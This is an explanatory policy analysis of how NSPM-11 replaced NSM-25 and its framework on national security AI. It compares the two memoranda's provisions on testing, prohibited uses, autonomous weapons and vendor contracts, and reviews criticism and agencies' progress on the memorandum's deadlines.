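The White House later published the wrong year for NSPM-11. A week after signing it, Trump issued NSPM-12 on cybersecurity, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on NSPM-12 dates NSPM-11 to June 2025. Anyone relying on that date would conclude that NSM-25 ended before the AI Action Plan came out. The year is clearly a mistake, since the fact sheet released with NSPM-11 mentions agreements from May 2026. Klare gives the date as June 6, which is off by only a day.

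### What the rescission covered

Trump defined eleven terms in NSPM-11, but "associated guidance" is not one of them. The phrase probably refers to the companion framework, which NSM-25 required and which Biden published on the same day as that memorandum. In section 3(c), Trump also ordered a new policy on the same subject, which would make little sense if he meant to keep the framework. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), posted four days after the signing, also treats the framework's protections as lost.

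The phrase probably does not cover everything agencies wrote to carry out NSM-25, such as the departments' own guidance on AI risks. In section 3(e), Trump told agency heads to update their relevant policies and guidance once the new government-wide guidance came out, which would make little sense if he had already canceled those documents. This is not certain, because section 3(e) also covers guidance unrelated to NSM-25. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, 3000.09, clearly survived, since the current version is older than NSM-25 and Trump ordered an update to it.

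NSM-25's classified annex most likely ended with the memorandum, though no public source confirms this. Section 3(f) does not mention the annex, but an annex is normally part of the document it belongs to. Trump ordered that a new classified annex be produced within 90 days but did not name anyone to write it. He could also have kept parts of the old annex in force through a classified instruction, and outsiders would have no way of knowing.

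### How the two memoranda compare

| Subject | NSM-25 and its framework | NSPM-11 | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption of AI | Agencies should use powerful AI, with extra safeguards for high-impact uses | Agencies should adopt AI faster and give staff frontier models "without delay" | Continues, with more emphasis on speed |
| Choice of vendors | Purchasing should be simple enough for inexperienced companies | Agencies should quickly bring in models from several vendors | Continues; the explicit call for several vendors is new |
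| Testing | AI Safety Institute seeks voluntary tests before release; security agencies develop classified tests | Defense and intelligence officials write standard test methods | Institute's role dropped; testing by security agencies continues |
| Civil liberties | Agencies weigh risks, test systems and train operators before high-impact uses | AI use must respect the Constitution and privacy law; commanders and agency heads are accountable | Specific safeguards dropped; general duty continues |
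| Prohibited uses | Nine listed uses | Censorship, ideological bias, and unauthorized or unlawful surveillance | List dropped; ban on ideological bias new |
| Autonomous weapons | Directive 3000.09 sets the rules | Directive 3000.09 sets the rules, but the Pentagon must update it and review it yearly | Continues; update and yearly review new |
| Dealings with AI companies | Voluntary cooperation | Voluntary cooperation on security; no company may be able to disable a system; agencies end contracts with repeat offenders | Cooperation continues; control and termination rules new |

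The prohibited uses changed most. The framework's list was specific enough that an official could often tell whether a planned system would break it. No agency could, for example, use AI to track people solely because they had exercised their right to free speech. NSPM-11 bans only surveillance that is "unauthorized or unlawful," so an agency's lawyers would first have to decide whether tracking those people was lawful. The public text of NSPM-11 also omits the framework's rule on human involvement in decisions to use nuclear weapons. The omission does not permit agencies to automate those decisions, which other policies or the new annex may cover.

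Trump also left out the Commerce Department. The Commerce Secretary received NSM-25 but is not among the 15 officials to whom Trump addressed NSPM-11. If the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation still tests frontier models, it now does so on some other basis, such as the AI Action Plan. Trump dropped Biden's plan for a State Department strategy on international AI norms and instead told the department to work with allies against threats from foreign AI.

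The memorandum's rules on contracts, in section 3(b), cover companies that have repeatedly shown a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policies in section 2. One of those policies is that no company may have the capability to prevent the use of a system, disable it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. A company that only asks for a limit during contract negotiations has arguably not done any of this. Some accounts make the rules sound more direct. Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* describes an order to end contracts with any company that tries to restrict how the government uses its AI. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, similarly refers to companies that "wish to limit" government use.

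Still, the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic makes the broader reading easy to understand. Jack Shanahan, who founded the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, told Breaking Defense that there was "no other interpretation" of where the memorandum came from. The final public text bans unauthorized surveillance but, unlike the draft Bloomberg described in April, does not require agencies to promise in their contracts that they won't conduct it.

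### The White House's reasons

The White House's *Fact Sheet* on NSPM-11 says that NSM-25 burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates" and fostered "single-vendor dependencies." It cites no provision of NSM-25 for either claim.

The charge of ideology has some basis, since Trump's officials disliked Biden's provisions on discrimination and climate goals, but these were small parts of a document mostly about subjects such as cyber threats, hiring and procurement. The companion framework's safeguards were more likely to slow agencies down. But safeguards such as realistic testing and operator training are hard to call ideological, and Trump asked for testing and training as well.

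There is also little sign that NSM-25 delayed adoption. According to the White House, the Pentagon announced agreements in May 2026 with eight leading AI companies to use their systems on its classified networks. NSM-25 was very likely still in force then, so either it was not much of an obstacle or the Pentagon was giving it little attention.

The charge about single vendors does not fit the text of NSM-25, in which Biden sought simpler purchasing partly to give the government a wide range of AI systems to choose from. But the Pentagon's reliance on Anthropic had shown that dependence on a single vendor was a real problem. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, told Breaking Defense that the new memorandum was less about the Anthropic lawsuits than about this kind of dependence. It would be fairer to criticize Biden for doing too little to prevent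 it. He did not require agencies to use several vendors, or require vendors to guarantee that their systems would stay available.

### Whether the protections survived

EPIC objected that NSPM-11 tells agencies to respect rights and privacy without explaining how, and that it contains no equivalent of Biden's framework.

EPIC's objection is correct about the memorandum itself, but EPIC did not discuss the policy that Trump ordered in section 3(c). He assigned that policy to the budget director and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body that sets rules for national security systems. The policy is supposed to match the rules for civilian agencies, such as M-25-21, as far as appropriate. It could therefore restore some of the safeguards that Trump removed, but EPIC's objection still holds until officials issue it.

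EPIC also criticized the memorandum for referring to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens," because these protections also cover noncitizens in the United States. The wording cannot take away anyone's constitutional rights, and the same passage requires agencies to follow the Constitution. The wording could matter more where the framework had protected noncitizens beyond what existing law required. For example, the framework barred AI from making the final determination of anyone's immigration classification, and NSPM-11 has no such rule.

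Two former officials, Nguyen and Michael Horowitz, were less critical in their separate assessments for the Council on Foreign Relations, *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Horowitz, who worked on military AI policy at the Pentagon under Biden, found "more continuity than change" after setting aside the rhetoric. He pointed out that experts from both parties had long argued for keeping humans accountable for military AI, and that NSM-25 took the same approach. His main doubt was whether anyone would trust the Trump White House to carry out such a policy.

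Horowitz helped write the Biden policies, so he knows them well, but he may also be inclined to think his work survived. Shanahan, who was not judging his own memorandum, also told Breaking Defense that he did not see "a dramatic break." They are right about the broad goals, testing and human responsibility. Their view is less convincing on prohibited uses, which Horowitz's assessment does not discuss.

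Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, thought the bigger change was in testing. Trump had moved it from a civilian standards body into the security agencies and made reliability a condition of the contract. Nguyen thought this could work if the agencies built the means to check the systems. But he said the memorandum leaves open whether the AI company, the executive branch, the courts or Congress decides which surveillance is lawful. He wanted Congress to decide, by writing the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance into legislation.

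The accountability provisions of NSPM-11 do not resolve Nguyen's question. Trump made commanders, directors and agency heads responsible "at every level of command" for seeing that AI use respects civil liberties, and told agencies to review their guidance every year. He did not create an outside body to check on them, and no one can enforce the memorandum in court. Biden had also left most oversight to the agencies.

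The most detailed reporting rule in NSPM-11 concerns contracts. An agency head who wants to keep working with a company that has broken the policy can waive termination for up to a year, but must personally report the waiver to two of the president's advisers within 30 days. Biden's framework also had one-year waivers, but they excused agencies from safeguards on their own use of AI. Trump tightened the government's control over AI companies while loosening the rules on how agencies may use AI, which helps explain why Klare called his June directives "more cautious" while EPIC saw him removing guardrails.

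### Which deadlines agencies met

Officials had until September 3, 2026 to finish the governance policy, the classified annex, the update to Directive 3000.09 and a roadmap for access to advanced computing. Seven more tasks were due by October 3, including faster procurement, standard test methods, a joint strategy on AI risks and first steps toward a "Strategic Reserve" of outside AI experts. Small Wars Journal (2026) lists the contract terminations among the 90-day tasks, but Trump set no deadline for them.

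As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report that officials have issued the governance policy or the updated directive, or begun to set up the reserve. This does not prove that they missed the deadlines. They could have finished the classified annex without announcing it. Agencies could also have completed the risk strategy and the test methods on time without publishing them, because both go to the president's advisers for review first.

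A new Directive 3000.09 would be easier to notice, because senators and technology companies were waiting for it. In a June letter to Defense Secretary Hegseth, Senator Gallego (2026) warned that a rapid update could endanger American troops and allies, and asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if it shortened testing or limited human judgment over the use of force. Shanahan thought 90 days was enough for modest changes but not for an overhaul. Some outside experts wanted substantial changes. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should also cover software that selects targets and decides when to strike. The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012 and last updated it in 2023, so even a yearly review would be a large change.

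Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on a November 30 Pentagon memo setting a goal of having a new command for drones and other unmanned systems ready for initial operations by October 2027. Her article does not mention a new version of the directive, though a short news report could easily leave it out.

The Pentagon published a related set of rules close to the September deadline. According to *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026), the Pentagon's chief information officer signed a 37-page instruction on August 31 that took effect on September 8. A human must approve any change AI makes to software functions that are critical to security or safety, and teams must keep records of the models they use. The instruction also calls for tools that can detect "unintended bias,"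 which evidently remained a concern after Biden's memorandum was replaced. Harper does not connect the instruction to NSPM-11. The instruction does not replace the companion framework, because it covers how the Pentagon develops and manages software.

### What governed agencies in the meantime

Trump's immediate rescission ended the companion framework on June 5. Since then, national security systems have had no government-wide rules on AI beyond the general principles in NSPM-11, unless officials have issued the new policy without public notice. Under the framework, as published by the White House, either the framework itself or the budget office's civilian guidance governed every use of AI by a federal agency. The civilian guidance does not apply to national security systems. Trump could have avoided this gap by keeping the framework until its replacement was ready.

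Agencies still had to follow the Constitution, federal surveillance law and any department guidance that survived the rescission. For weapons, the Department of Defense had *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, and the last version that appears to be public dates from January 2023. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and it would have stayed in force until the Pentagon replaced it. By Gallego's account, it also requires testing to ensure that weapons work as intended, limits where they can operate and lets operators stop them. However, NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that the directive does not set specific testing protocols for AI.

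NSPM-12 added cybersecurity rules a week after the rescission. According to the White House text, it requires national security systems to meet or exceed civilian cybersecurity standards unless the Committee on National Security Systems decides otherwise, and it lets the committee order agencies to act against threats. These rules protect the systems from attack but do not address harm to people from misuse of AI.

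Congress had also imposed some duties that Trump could not rescind by memorandum. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the defense act for fiscal year 2026 required the Pentagon to develop a standard way of assessing the AI models it uses and guidelines for buying future ones. By the summer of 2026, lawmakers were working on further provisions for the next year's act. A Senate committee had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reported.
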